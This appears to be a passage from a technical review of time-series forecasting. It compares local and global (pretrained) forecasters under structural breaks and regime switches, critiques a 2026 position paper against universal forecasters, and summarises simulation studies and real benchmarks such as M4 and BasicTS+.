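Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, prove the general result for linear regressions whose coefficients and noise variance may both change at the break. The expected squared error is the new noise variance times $1+B+E$, where $B$ is the squared bias and $E$ the estimation error. As the window extends further back before the break, $B$ can only grow and, provided the noise was no stronger before the break than after it, $E$ can only shrink. The best window can therefore start before the break. The optimal share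 of old data is larger when the coefficients changed little, when the noise became stronger at the break, and when there are few observations after it. In the example, if the noise variance rises from 1 to 4 at the break, keeping all the old data helps for shifts up to 0.69 instead of 0.33.

The proof requires predictors that are independent of the noise at all times, which rules out past values of the series. Pesaran and Timmermann acknowledge that this is often unrealistic and use simulations for other cases. *Finite sample forecast properties and window length under breaks in cointegrated systems*, a later working paper from Nottingham's Granger Centre, shows that old data can also help when several drifting series keep a long-run relation to each other.

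The forecaster usually knows neither the size nor the date of the break. Pesaran and Timmermann found in their simulations that testing for a break first can improve forecasts, but that the gain depends heavily on how well the test locates the date. As alternatives, they propose choosing the window that would have forecast best in the recent past, or averaging forecasts from windows of different lengths. *Forecast combination across estimation windows* (Pesaran and Pick, 2011) derives that such averages have a lower error than a single window for all but the smallest breaks. The example agrees with this when the single window is the full history. At a shift of 1, the average adds 0.235 to the error and the full history adds 0.82, while a forecaster who knows the break date adds only 0.1.

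A pretrained forecaster does not re-estimate its parameters after a break, so it has to weigh old against new values in its context window. It can do this only if its internal representation encodes the break. Choi and colleagues tested this with windows of 128 values that contained a shift in mean halfway, a change in variance halfway, a trend, or no change. They trained a linear classifier to identify the type from the models' representations and scored it from 0 to 1, where guessing gives about 0.25. Chronos-2 scored 0.92 on large changes, where the mean shifted by roughly three to eight standard deviations of the series. It scored 0.68 when the changes were a quarter as large and 0.40 when they were about an eighth as large. With windows of 512 values, the last two scores rose to 0.89 and 0.64. A classifier that used only summary statistics such as the mean and quantiles did slightly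 better than Chronos-2 on the large changes and clearly worse on the smaller ones. Chronos-2 therefore represents breaks that happened long enough ago, but these tests included no forecasts and no mean or variance shifts near the end of the window.

### Regimes written into the equations

Statisticians have long built regimes directly into forecasting models. In a threshold autoregression, which Howell Tong developed from the late 1970s, the regime depends on whether an observed value lies above or below a threshold $c$:

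$$x_{t+1}=\begin{cases}\mu_1+\phi_1x_t+\varepsilon_{t+1} & \text{if } x_t\le c,\\ \mu_2+\phi_2x_t+\varepsilon_{t+1} & \text{if } x_t>c.\end{cases}$$

With $c=0$, both constants zero, and the coefficients 0.9 and 0.1 that caused a gap between two groups of series earlier, the best forecast is $-1.35$ after a value of $-1.5$ and $0.15$ after $+1.5$. The series switches between two rules, but one function of the latest value always gives the best forecast. A flexible global model can learn that function, though a linear one can't. So some apparent changes of rule over time are a single nonlinear rule and don't violate the assumption behind global models.

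In a Markov-switching model, which the economist James Hamilton applied to American recessions in 1989, the regime $s_t$ is hidden and changes by chance:

$$x_{t+1}=\mu_{s_{t+1}}+\phi_{s_{t+1}}x_t+\varepsilon_{t+1},\qquad P(s_{t+1}=j\mid s_t=i)=p_{ij} .$$

The best forecast is again a probability-weighted average, now over the regimes. The machine is the simplest case, with levels 0 and 1, no autoregression, no noise and a switching probability of 0.02.

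Now suppose the meter adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The machine is known to have been off until now, and then the meter shows 1 three times in a row. The best forecast of the next reading is only 0.15 after the first 1, because a meter error is more likely than a switch. It rises to 0.56 after the second and 0.89 after the third. At this switching rate, a forecast that rose faster would overreact to outliers. If switches were more frequent, the best forecast would rise faster, so the right speed depends on the switching rate, which is hard to estimate from a short history.

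This forecast is also a fixed function of the history, so a global model with a long window can in principle learn to handle regimes that recur at a stable rate, with some delay after each switch. A one-off change to a new rule is harder, because the training data contain no example of it. Whether networks or separate detectors identify regimes quickly enough on real data is an empirical question.

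### The category-error argument

Dai, Cai and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection to global models in *Position*. They argue that universal pretrained forecasters rest on a category error. They call images and language modalities, because examples of each share a meaning and a structure, but they call time series a container, a format for numbers with time stamps. In their view, spikes in a share price, a heartbeat recording and a turbine's vibration have only their shape in common, so a model can't apply what it learned about one to the others.

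They formalise this with symmetries, transformations that leave the meaning of the data unchanged. A cat moved to the left of a photograph is still a cat, and this lets a vision model learn from far fewer examples. The symmetries of a collection are those that all its domains share:

$$G_{\text{univ}}=\bigcap_k \text{Stab}(\mathcal{D}_k) ,$$

where $\text{Stab}(\mathcal{D}_k)$ is the set of transformations that preserve the rules of domain $k$. Dai and colleagues argue that the domains contradict one another. Financial returns can be rescaled freely, for example, while the amplitude of a heartbeat carries a diagnosis. They conclude that only the transformation that changes nothing is left, that a universal model gains no simplification from shared structure, and that the number of samples it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the series.

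Several steps in this argument don't hold up:

- One failed symmetry does not make the intersection trivial. Dai and colleagues would have to rule out every transformation, and they discuss only rescaling.
- Rescaling is a weak counterexample for forecasting. Doubling a heartbeat's amplitude may change the diagnosis, but the next beat of the doubled trace will probably still be about twice as high, and the forecaster needs nothing more. Normalisation relies on this.
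- They cite a theorem from control theory by which some linear system can generate any given sequence, so no sequence is impossible. Forecasting depends on which sequences are probable. Any string of letters could occur in a text as well, and language models still work.
- The exponential sample requirement is a worst case for learning an arbitrary function. A single AR(1) process with Gaussian noise can also produce every possible sequence, yet a few dozen observations are enough to estimate its one coefficient fairly well.

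Transfer between domains does not require a shared symmetry, as the detergent and toy examples showed. Dai and colleagues object that a window may not contain enough information to distinguish two processes. For example, the history 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 could come from a random walk with upward drift, which would continue to about 6, or from a control system that slows down as it approaches a target of 10. A model given only these numbers has to average the two futures.

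The second process can't produce this history, though, because a system that closes a fixed share of the remaining distance takes smaller steps each time. If it goes from 1 to 2, its next values are 2.9, 3.7 and 4.4. The general point still holds, since noisy windows can be ambiguous, and the resulting loss is the specialisation gap. But five values is a very short window for models that accept thousands, and a local forecaster with the same five values would be just as uncertain.

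The argument is stronger as a case for giving models context. A label such as "share price" or "temperature controller" is information that the numbers may lack and that a model built for one area already includes. Dai and colleagues support large models that pool data from related domains such as energy and traffic, and they describe the distinction between container and modality as a spectrum. How much pooling is appropriate is therefore a question of degree, which only measurements can settle.

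The paper is weak on measurements. It explains the good results of large models by claiming that larger models become more accurate on familiar data but less accurate on unfamiliar data, and it cites Yao, Yang and colleagues (2024), *Towards Neural Scaling Laws for Time Series Foundation Models*, for this. That study found nearly the opposite. It trained networks with a thousand to 100 million parameters on about 17 billion observations, and errors fell with size on both familiar and unfamiliar datasets. Percentage errors fell faster on the unfamiliar ones, where the networks needed about 3 million parameters to beat exponential smoothing. The one contrary finding is that the special design features of two existing models, Moirai and Chronos, helped mainly on familiar data and reduced the gains from size on unfamiliar data.

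*On foundation models for time series*, a blog post of 5 March 2026, replies to Dai and colleagues and points out that they offer no experiments. The post still treats negative transfer as a serious problem. It cites a study in which training one small network on all datasets together helped on only about half of them and did considerable harm on sales and cloud-computing data. The post also answers the argument from the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no algorithm is best on every possible problem. It replies that the series people want to forecast are a small subset of all possible ones, and that some domains share causes, as energy and transport both depend on the weather. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (2026) has since given the sceptics some support. It tests pretrained forecasters on very simple processes that classical methods handle almost perfectly, and the results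 suggest that the models rely more on matching patterns than on basic temporal logic. This is a criticism of current models and does not show that a universal model is impossible.

### What the blindness bound limits

Dai and colleagues also blame the category error for the trouble that global models have with change over time. A model trained on incompatible domains degenerates, they suggest, into an expensive smoothing filter that cannot react to outside events. They present the degeneration as a hypothesis. The formal part is what they call the Autoregressive Blindness Bound, which comes from Xu, Wang and Xu (2024), in *Intervention-Aware Forecasting*. There the next value is $F(X,U)$, where $X$ is the history and $U$ an outside intervention that the model does not see and that is independent of the history. For a single value, every forecast $f(X)$ then satisfies

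$$\mathbb{E}\big[(F(X,U)-f(X))^2\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(F(X,U)\mid X)\big] .$$

This is the law of total variance again, with an unseen intervention in place of the unseen process. For the machine, $U$ is 1 when the operator switches and 0 otherwise, so the right-hand side is $0.02\times0.98=0.0196$, which equals the error of the best forecast.

The bound holds for every function of the history, so the same lower bound applies to exponential smoothing fitted to one series, a network for one domain, a universal pretrained model and the area-specific models that Dai and colleagues recommend. The proof does not involve the number of series or domains in the training data, and therefore does not support the claim that blindness to interventions results from pooling different domains.

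Only more information can reduce the lowest attainable error. Xu and colleagues show that knowing an independent intervention removes that intervention's contribution to this error. Partial knowledge also helps. If a bulletin announces 90% of the machine's switches one step ahead and gives a false alarm on 1% of the other steps, the lowest attainable MSE falls from 0.0196 to 0.0083. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) presents a benchmark based on the difference between forecasts from past values alone and forecasts that also use future values of the drivers, such as planned prices. Pretrained models can use such inputs too, as Chronos-2 did with the record of the shop's opening days. The relevant difference between forecasters is therefore their inputs, whether they are global or local.

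The bound also applies to processes whose forecasting rule never changes, so it has less to do with changing rules than its use in the argument suggests. Xu and colleagues draw the interventions independently from one fixed distribution, which also describes the ordinary noise in an AR(1) process with a fixed rule. In a linear system, the floor depends only on the intervention's variance and the system's sensitivity. Dai and colleagues describe it as proportional to the intervention's magnitude and variance, but a large constant intervention adds nothing because the best forecast already includes its average effect. For nonlinear systems, Xu and colleagues also give a simpler version of the bound based on the gradient of $F$. This approximation can overstate the floor when the response levels off, as sales do when the stock runs out.

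Dai and colleagues anticipate the objection that the bound is a tautology, since no model can account for what it does not observe. They answer that the bound is useful because it refutes the belief that a large enough model could learn a prior that stands in for all future interventions, including unique shocks. They are right that no amount of training reveals the date of an unannounced switch. But the proof assumes a fixed distribution, which does not include unique shocks. For recurring events, a prior learned from many series is useful, just as the 2% switching rate is useful at a horizon of 12 steps.

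### Time to recovery

Since forecasters can't avoid such misses, Dai and colleagues want benchmarks to measure how quickly a model recovers from them. If a break occurs at time $t_I$, $E(t)$ is the error at time $t$, and $E_{\text{baseline}}$ is the average error in a stable period before the break, the time to recovery is

$$\text{TTR}=\min\{k\ge1 : E(t_I+k)\le E_{\text{baseline}}\} .$$

Time to recovery separates the problem of missing a change from the problem of handling old data poorly afterwards. The best forecaster for the noiseless machine misses every switch but recovers in one step, because a single reading reveals the new level. A forecaster that handles old data poorly recovers slowly. An average over a whole test period mixes the two effects.

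The formula needs repair, however, because it counts a single lucky forecast as a recovery. Suppose the level of a series with unit noise variance shifts by 1 and a model keeps forecasting the old level. Its squared error still falls below the baseline on 48% of steps, so its average time to recovery is about two steps although it never adapts. After a shift of 3, the average is 44 steps. Averaging the error over several steps before comparing it with the baseline would largely remove this flaw. If the series becomes noisier after the break, even a perfect model's error may never return permanently to the old baseline, so the fair comparison is with a model fitted to the new regime.

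Dai and colleagues acknowledge that an erratic model may recover by chance. They suggest also measuring the share of true breaks that a system flags within a short delay. That share ignores false alarms, so a detector that raises an alarm at every step would score 100%. Both measures require known break dates, which are available in simulations but rarely in real datasets.

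## Simulations in which the true processes are known

Researchers who generate series know how many forecasting rules a collection contains and when a rule changes. For some processes they can also calculate the lowest error any forecaster could reach. They can increase the differences between series step by step, which nobody can do with a retailer's sales records.

### One process or a hundred

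*Global Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara, 2020) compares local and global models on five kinds of simulated process. Two are linear. In the AR(3) process, each value depends on the previous three, and in the seasonal process, each value depends on the one a year earlier. The other three are the threshold autoregression described above, the chaotic logistic map from population biology, and the Mackey-Glass equation, a delayed-feedback model of white blood cell counts in leukaemia.

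They built four kinds of dataset from each process. For the AR(3) process, these were a single series of up to 1,800 values, up to 100 series of 18 values, 100 series of up to 180 values, and 100 series of up to 180 values with different coefficients for each series. Only the last kind is heterogeneous.

The local models were autoregressions with 2, 3 or 10 past values, each fitted to one series at a time. Their global counterpart, pooled regression, fits a single linear autoregression to all series. The other global models were a feed-forward network, gradient-boosted decision trees, and a recurrent network, which keeps an internal memory as it processes each series. To reduce the effect of chance on the comparison, the researchers repeated each AR(3), seasonal and logistic scenario on 1,000 simulated datasets, and the scenarios that needed more computation on 100.

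They measured errors mainly with SMAPE, the absolute error as a percentage of the average of the forecast and the actual value. The table below shows the AR(3) results at the largest data sizes. Only comparisons within a column are meaningful, because the series differ between columns.

| | One series of 1,800 | 100 series of 18, one process | 100 series of 180, one process | 100 series of 180, 100 processes |
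|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local AR(2) | 17.48 | 18.79 | 21.17 | **19.93** |
| Local AR(3) | **17.47** | 19.53 | 21.22 | 19.95 |
| Local AR(10) | 17.55 | 32.92 | 21.63 | 20.34 |
| Pooled regression, 3 past values | – | **17.71** | **21.07** | 21.72 |
| Recurrent network, 3 past values | 18.04 | 18.12 | 21.37 | 21.78 |
| Recurrent network, 10 past values | – | – | 21.22 | 20.88 |
| Boosted trees, 10 past values | – | – | 21.72 | 21.85 |

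When the series are short and come from one process, pooling is much more accurate than fitting a separate model to each series. Local AR(10) has to estimate ten coefficients from 18 values, and its error is 86% higher than that of pooled regression. At 180 values, the advantage of pooling over local AR(2) shrinks to half a percent. With 100 different processes, pooled regression is instead 9.0% worse than local AR(2), and the recurrent network with 10 past values is 4.8% worse. Even then, local AR(10) is less accurate than pooled regression and the recurrent networks when the series are short. This agrees with the theory, in which separate models are more accurate only when the series exceed a certain length.

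The recurrent network also behaved as the theory of longer windows predicts. Going from 3 to 10 past values cut its error from 21.78 to 20.88 in the heterogeneous collection, but only from 21.37 to 21.22 when all series shared one process. Pooled regression gained nothing from the extra values in either case, because its coefficients cannot change with the window. The boosted trees improved by about 6% in both collections, so their gain is not evidence that they had learned to tell the processes apart.

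Global models did better on the nonlinear processes. On 100 different threshold processes, the trees had the lowest error, 25.82, and pooled regression was 3.3% worse. The local threshold model has the same form as the true processes, but it came last, 12.7% above the trees, because 240 values were too few to fit it well. On the logistic map, the trees, the recurrent network, local autoregression and pooled regression finished within 0.7% of each other. On the Mackey-Glass series, the recurrent network had an error of 6.76, compared with 10.87 for local autoregression and 11.95 for pooled regression.

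Flexible models were still less accurate when the series followed different equations. When all Mackey-Glass series followed one equation, the trees had an error of 0.45. With 100 equations, their error was 9.59, about twenty times as high, while the error of local autoregression rose by only about a third. Some of the trees' increase must come from the new series being harder to forecast, but its size suggests that the trees could no longer identify which equation each series followed.

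The researchers also mixed series from four versions of the logistic map and gave the global models each series' group label as an input. The label reduced the recurrent network's error by 4.2%, the feed-forward network's by 1.9% and the trees' by 0.9%. Pooled regression's error did not change, because a label in a linear regression only shifts the forecast up or down, and the groups differed in how past values determine the next one.

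The 2020 study therefore found that local linear models are the most accurate when the series follow different linear rules and are long enough, and that flexible global models match or beat them almost everywhere else. The added flexibility could take much more computing time. On one threshold dataset, the recurrent network took three hours and the trees ten seconds. The simulations covered only cases where heterogeneity was absent or complete, and the researchers compared fitted models only with each other, so the results don't show how much of the recurrent network's 4.8% deficit a better-trained global model could have avoided.

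### GalaxyTS and its exact gaps

Khoury, Omari and Schuster (2026), in *Learning What to Share*, built a synthetic dataset, GalaxyTS, in which they can calculate that avoidable part. It has 512 independent series of 12,000 steps. Each series adds up four components, and each component is a damped echo of its own past plus fresh noise:

$$y_k(t)=\varphi\,y_k(t-P_k)+\sqrt{1-\varphi^2}\;u_k(t),\qquad x(t)=\sum_{k=1}^{4}\sqrt{w_k}\;y_k(t).$$

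The delays $P_k$ are 108, 122, 136 and 150 steps for every series. The noise $u_k$ is smooth over a few steps. Series differ only in their weights $w_k$, which add up to 1, so one series mostly repeats what happened 108 steps ago and another what happened 150 steps ago. Every series has a variance of 1.

The forecasters receive 96 past values, fewer than the shortest delay. No two values inside a window are therefore a full delay apart, and windows from all 512 series have the same statistical properties. The future does lie one delay away from values in the window. For steps 55 to 96 ahead, all four echo sources fall inside it, and the best forecast for a series works out as

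$$\varphi\,\big[w_1x(t{+}h{-}108)+w_2x(t{+}h{-}122)+w_3x(t{+}h{-}136)+w_4x(t{+}h{-}150)\big].$$

Suppose $\varphi$ is 0.9 and one series has the weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Its own rule has an MSE of 0.58 at these steps. If each weight averages 0.25 across the collection, the best shared rule uses 0.25 for all four weights and has an MSE of 0.80 on this series.

A separation parameter $s$ between 0 and 1 sets how far the series differ. Each series has a position on a flat map with four spiral arms, like a galaxy, and that position determines its weights. Each arm is a family of 128 series that lean towards the same delay. At $s=0$ the arms wind around each other, so members of different families can have nearly the same rule. As $s$ rises, the arms unwind, and the average weight on a family's own delay grows from about 0.32 to 0.59. The echo strength $\varphi$ also rises, from 0.5 to 0.9.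 Growing gaps in GalaxyTS therefore reflect both stronger echoes and larger differences between series, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

All the noise is Gaussian and the covariances are known, so the best forecasts are linear and their errors follow from matrix algebra. For one series, the optimal forecaster uses the covariance between that series' past and future. The optimal shared forecaster uses the average of these covariances over all series. The difference in error is the specialisation gap. At a horizon of 96 steps, the exact errors are:

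| Separation $s$ | 0 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE of the best shared forecaster | 0.926 | 0.900 | 0.868 | 0.830 |
| MSE of the best series-specific forecasters | 0.900 | 0.856 | 0.803 | 0.713 |
| Gap, as a share of the shared error | 2.8% | 4.9% | 7.5% | 14.1% |
| Share of the gap closed by one forecaster per family | 9% | 23% | 53% | 77% |
| Share closed by one forecaster per group of similar rules | 70% | 74% | 71% | 79% |

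On the simulated test data, the gap grows from 2.8% to 14.2% at horizon 96 and from 0.7% to 9.6% at horizon 720. It is smaller at horizon 720 because most of those steps depend on the window only through echoes of echoes, which are weaker, so no model can predict much there.

The last two rows of the table compare two ways of grouping series. For the last row, Khoury and colleagues estimated a linear forecasting map for every series and sorted the series into four groups with similar maps. One ideal forecaster per group closes at least 70% of the gap at every level of separation. Grouping by the families that generated the data closes only 9% when the families overlap. A retailer who groups products by department risks the same problem, because products in one department may need different forecasting maps.

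### Which series should share a correction

Ideal forecasters exist only in theory, so the researchers also trained real ones. They fitted three neural forecasters to all series together and froze their weights. They then added four small trainable corrections, called experts, and used a blend of two for each series. The baseline was a single correction shared by all series, with as many parameters as the four experts combined. The table gives each method's improvement over this baseline as a percentage of the exact gap.

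| How a series gets its two experts | Horizon 96, $s=0$ | Horizon 96, $s=1$ | Horizon 720, $s=0$ | Horizon 720, $s=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, then fixed | −1.0 | −0.1 | −1.4 | −0.4 |
| Chosen anew from each context window | −1.1 | −0.3 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| By similarity of estimated rules, equal blend | 55.1 | 47.9 | 50.5 | 42.5 |
| Learned blend, fixed for each series | 70.8 | 79.2 | 58.0 | 64.0 |

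These percentages differ slightly from the share of the gap closed, because the trained baseline isn't exactly as good as the best shared forecaster. They are also sensitive at $s=0$, where the gap is tiny. But the ranking is clear. A learned blend that stays with the series recovers most of the available gain, grouping by rule recovers about half, and extra parameters without useful assignments recover none.

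Choosing experts from the current window failed because the window contains no information about the weights. Adding the window to a blend that already depends on the series' identity made no consistent difference. The researchers chose delays longer than the window, which guaranteed this failure, so the result doesn't show that window-based methods fail on real series.

They also tried a window of 720 steps, which does contain the echoes. The error of the single shared correction at $s=1$ fell from about 0.84 to about 0.44, far below the 0.72 that the best series-specific forecasters achieve on the same test data with 96 steps. For these series, lengthening the window helped more than any amount of specialisation could with the short one. Fixed blends still reduced the frozen forecasters' error by about 14%, but choosing experts from the window improved on the single correction by only about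 1.1%. The networks evidently did not learn to identify the series from the window, although it contained the necessary information. The exact errors apply only to the 96-step window, so the size of the remaining gap is unknown.

### Pretrained forecasters on known processes

The networks in both studies were trained on the simulated series. Ebrahim and colleagues tested pretrained forecasters, without such training, on 7,200 series from nine processes. The series had 24 to 200 observations, and the forecasts covered 12 steps. For each combination of process and length, they divided each method's average MASE by that of the best method. A pretrained model's worst result roughly measures how much accuracy is lost by using one function for all series.

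Google's TimesFM-3 was never more than 1.31 times as bad as the best method. The worst cases for the other pretrained models were 2.18 (TimesFM-2.5), 2.24 (TiRex), 2.75 (Chronos-2) and 3.06 (Chronos-Bolt). AutoARIMA, which selects and fits an ARIMA model for each series, had a worst case of 2.22. Typically the differences were much smaller, and all the pretrained models except Chronos-Bolt stayed within about 4% of the best.

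AutoARIMA did worst on two years of monthly data, where it never selected a seasonal model. On seasonal ARIMA series of four years or more, its error was 21% to 24% lower than that of TimesFM-3. So here too, the choice between local and global models depends on the length of the history. An ARIMA model given the correct structure, with only the coefficients to estimate, beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of 16 cases. On short non-seasonal series, having to choose the structure added 10% to 14% to AutoARIMA's error.

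*The Simulacrum* (2026) suggests why a network can beat AutoARIMA even on ARIMA data. AutoARIMA selects one structure and one set of coefficients and forecasts as if they were true. A network trained on many simulated ARIMA series learns to approximate the best forecast for the whole mixture, the shared optimum $g^*$ of the theory. On short series, this can work better than a local model, which must estimate its structure and coefficients from few observations.

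TimesFM-3 was not always robust. On steps 25 to 48, it and two other pretrained models forecast a decline for a growth curve that had levelled off. On the series with a sudden jump in level inside the window, TimesFM-3 was slightly more accurate than the classical methods. Its 80% intervals covered 83% to 89% of the outcomes and were about half as wide as the classical ones, because the jump had inflated the classical estimates of the noise. However, this tests only a change in level, since the series follows the same rule after the jump as before.

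### Simulated regime switches

In *Beyond Average Error through Oracle-Informed Stress Tests for Time-Series Forecasting*, Lin, Zuo and colleagues (2026) simulated processes that switch between regimes. They compared 24 forecasters: 15 networks and other models trained on the simulated data, five frozen pretrained models and four statistical methods. Each received 512 past values and forecast up to 192 steps. Because the equations were known, they could split every error into unavoidable noise and the distance from the best forecast.

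When Lin and colleagues made the switches more frequent, 14 of the 24 forecasters, including all five pretrained models, had a higher MSE but came closer to the best forecast. More frequent switching can have this effect even if a forecaster handles regimes no better, as the machine that switches between 0 and 1 kilowatt shows. If its switching probability rises from 2% to 25%, the best forecast 12 steps ahead when the machine is off moves from 0.19 to 0.50, which is the long-run average. Even a crude forecaster gets that right, while the lowest possible MSE at that step rises from 0.156 to 0.25. Lin and colleagues suggest a similar explanation.

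They then tested the patterns they had found on three new batches of simulated data, with predictions fixed in advance. They expected faster switching to push forecasts away from the optimum at short horizons and towards it at long ones. The long-horizon prediction held in every batch, but at short horizons the forecasts also moved closer to the optimum. Several other patterns that had looked convincing in the first ten simulations disappeared, which is a reason for caution about small simulation studies in general.

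In a further experiment, they changed partway through how strongly four linked series influence each other. Only 0.7% to 3.9% of the rise in expected error came from forecasts moving further from the optimum. The rest was unavoidable noise. The systems were linear, and a small increase in distance from the optimum does not show how large that distance was to begin with. Still, a jump in error after a change is weak evidence that a model has failed to adapt.

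A simulation in *Source Exclusion in Regime-Gated Forecasting* (2026) shows how a model can gain from representing regimes explicitly. In one regime, a predictor raises the next value by 0.8 times its size, and in the other it lowers the next value by the same amount. A pooled linear model averages the two effects to about zero, so the predictor looks useless. Models that first estimated the regime recovered much more of the signal. The task was easy, however, because the simulation included a second variable that identified the current regime with about 98% accuracy. A flexible pooled model given that variable could in principle have learned the same rule.

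*Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (2026) studies a system that chooses among several forecasters. On data with switches between regimes, allowing for two regimes cut the cost by 43%, from 0.178 to 0.101. On data without switches, it raised the cost by only 0.002. The cost fell by less in the 20 rounds after each switch (0.061) than it did overall (0.077), although the paper attributes the gain mostly to the period just after a switch. The experiment used three simulated runs, and the system was given the true parameters. A real system has to estimate them, often from a few switches, so the 43% figure is optimistic.

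### From simulated to real series

The researchers' choices determine the size of every gap in these experiments. GalaxyTS has a 14% gap because its designers gave the series certain weights, delays and echo strengths, and Khoury and colleagues do not present it as a model of any real dataset. It shows that differences of this kind can make a shared forecaster that much worse. Finding out how much an actual retailer's products differ requires real data.

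The main advantage of testing pretrained models on new simulated series is that those series can't have been in the training data, but the same type of process may have been. Ebrahim and colleagues point out that synthetic training data contains autoregressive and seasonal series, level shifts and sparse spikes, much like their own test processes. They can't tell whether or in which direction this affects their results. The synthetic series used to pretrain the forecaster *TempoPFN* (2025) include processes with two regimes, each with an 85% to 99.9% chance of continuing at every step. Such a model could score well on a simulated regime switch because it was trained on very similar series.

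Simulated processes have something in common with real ones. In *Tafsut*, Si Salem, Doroch and colleagues (2026) trained a forecaster's main network on simulated series alone. The forecaster ranked first among models of this kind on two public benchmarks of mostly real data, and it became competitive with the leading open models after further training on real series.

Specific findings from simulations are hard to check on real data. *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 on controlled synthetic patterns, then looked for the same strengths and weaknesses in published benchmarks. This failed because benchmarks compare different models on the same dataset, whereas the paper needed to compare one model's accuracy across datasets with different patterns. A proper check would need real datasets whose generating process is known, and there are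 almost none.

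## Comparisons on real collections of series

To compare local and global models on real data, researchers train both on the earlier part of each series and measure their errors on the last part. This shows which model was more accurate, but to find out why, they have to change one part of the setup at a time.

### Information and capacity on M4

The M4 competition collection contains 100,000 series from many domains, measured at hourly to yearly intervals. In 2021 Montero-Manso and Hyndman trained global models, each fitted to all the series together, and forecast one step ahead. These models used only the last 12 values because the shortest series were too short for more. The local methods, fitted to each series separately, used its whole history and the length of its seasonal cycle.

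| Method | One model for | MASE |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA, selected automatically | each series | 0.762 |
| Exponential smoothing | each series | 0.764 |
| Linear model | all series | 0.928 |
| Linear model | each frequency | 0.856 |
| Neural network | all series | 0.815 |
| Neural network | each frequency | 0.763 |
| Neural network with features of each series | all series | 0.760 |

The global linear model has 12 coefficients for 100,000 series, and its error was 22% higher than ARIMA's. A small network with the same 12 inputs reduced this gap to 7%, so the extra capacity helped. Part of the improvement may come from the training objective, though, because the network minimised absolute errors, which MASE measures, while the linear model minimised squared errors.

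The remaining 7% excess disappeared when Montero-Manso and Hyndman trained one network per frequency, or gave a single network the frequency and other features calculated from each series. Without this information, the input does not show whether twelve values cover twelve years of a yearly series or half a day of an hourly one. The features help to identify the process behind a window, so they shrink the specialisation gap. Capacity was also necessary, since the linear models had an error of 0.856 even with one model per frequency. The global network's lead of 0.002 over ARIMA is too small to matter.

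The 12-value limit was a serious handicap for the global models. On 617 monthly series from M1, an older competition, a global linear model with 25 past values beat all the local methods. It had 25 parameters, while the ARIMA models had about 1,600 in total. Its error fell by almost 30% when the window grew from 12 to 13 values, which let the model compare the latest month with the same month a year earlier.

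Montero-Manso and Hyndman also divided M4's monthly series into ten random groups and fitted a linear model to each group. These models were more accurate than both a single linear model and the local methods. The series in a random group are no more alike than those in the full collection, so the gain must come from the additional parameters. The local methods fitted the past better than the global models did but lost more accuracy on new data because they overfitted.

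### Similar pasts and different futures

The M4 test suggests that a global model needs extra information when the window does not identify the series. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how often this happens in *Exploring Progress in Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*. Their benchmark, BasicTS+, runs more than 45 forecasting models on 20 datasets with the same data processing, training and scoring. This matters because published results for the same model on the same data differ widely. For one traffic model, the error in their run was 33% below the worst published figure.

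For every time $t$ and every pair of series $i$ and $j$, they calculate the cosine similarity of the two past windows, $A^P_{t,i,j}$, and of the values that follow, $A^F_{t,i,j}$. A pair is indistinguishable at that time if its pasts are similar (above 0.9) and its futures are not (below 0.5). The main measure is the share of such pairs among all pairs with similar pasts:

$$r_2=\frac{\#\{(t,i,j):\ A^P_{t,i,j}>0.9 \text{ and } A^F_{t,i,j}<0.5\}}{\#\{(t,i,j):\ A^P_{t,i,j}>0.9\}} .$$

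A second measure, $r_1$, divides the same count by the total number of pairs. Both measures were high for four collections of traffic sensors and very low for weather, electricity consumption, exchange rates and readings from power-grid transformers.

To test whether the measures predict anything, Shao and colleagues removed the trainable labels that STID, a small network, attaches to each series. The table gives the mean absolute error, which can be compared only within a row.

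| Dataset | Indistinguishable pairs | With series labels | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Los Angeles | many | 3.12 | 3.58 |
| Traffic, San Francisco Bay Area | many | 1.56 | 1.80 |
| Exchange rates | few | 0.0325 | 0.0312 |
| Electrical transformers | few | 1.63 | 1.41 |

Removing the labels raised the error by 15% on both traffic datasets and lowered it by 13% on the transformer data. The labels play the same role as the features in the M4 test. They can also replace much more complicated network designs. On another traffic dataset, STID had an error of 18.35 with 0.12 million parameters, while the most accurate networks, one of which had 25 million parameters, reached 18.32.

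The measures are cruder than this result suggests. They compare realised futures, whereas the specialisation gap compares the best forecasts. Two sensors with identical rules can therefore count as indistinguishable because of an accident near one of them. The formula also does not subtract the average level. Suppose one product sells 100, 110, 100 and 110 units and another sells 110, 100, 110 and 100. Their movements are exactly opposite, but their cosine similarity is 0.995. Series that stay far above zero therefore nearly always have similar futures by this standard, and a low $r_2$ does not show that they share a rule. The number of series may also explain part of the difference, since the traffic datasets contain hundreds and the other two in the table have seven or eight.

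Ren and Wu (2025), in *Two-stage hybrid models for enhancing forecasting accuracy on heterogeneous time series*, define heterogeneity relative to a particular model. They fit a global network and measure heterogeneity as the share of series whose errors still contain a predictable pattern. This avoids treating series as heterogeneous just because they look different, when they may follow the same forecasting rule. But a leftover pattern can also mean that the network was too small or badly trained.

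Shao and colleagues also sort datasets by their behaviour over time. Traffic has clear, stable cycles. Readings from electrical transformers have cycles too, but their level drifts, and exchange rates have hardly any visible pattern. On two traffic datasets, the best linear model's error was 35% and 39% higher than that of the best of three transformer networks from 2021 and 2022. On two datasets of electrical transformer readings, it was 4% and 8% lower. Training curves suggest a reason for this difference. On the drifting data, one network learned patterns that did not last, so its error on later data began to rise after about two passes through the training data, while its error on the training period kept falling. On the traffic data, the linear model could not fit even the training period well.

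The finding that linear models win on drifting data already looked weaker in the same benchmark, where PatchTST, a newer transformer network, did about as well as the linear models on such datasets. The researchers assigned datasets to the three types by inspecting plots, and they acknowledge that the problem of measuring predictability is unsolved. A retailer could use the typology as a reason to try simple models first on unstable series, but the typology includes no threshold for when to switch.

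### Pool size, retail and energy

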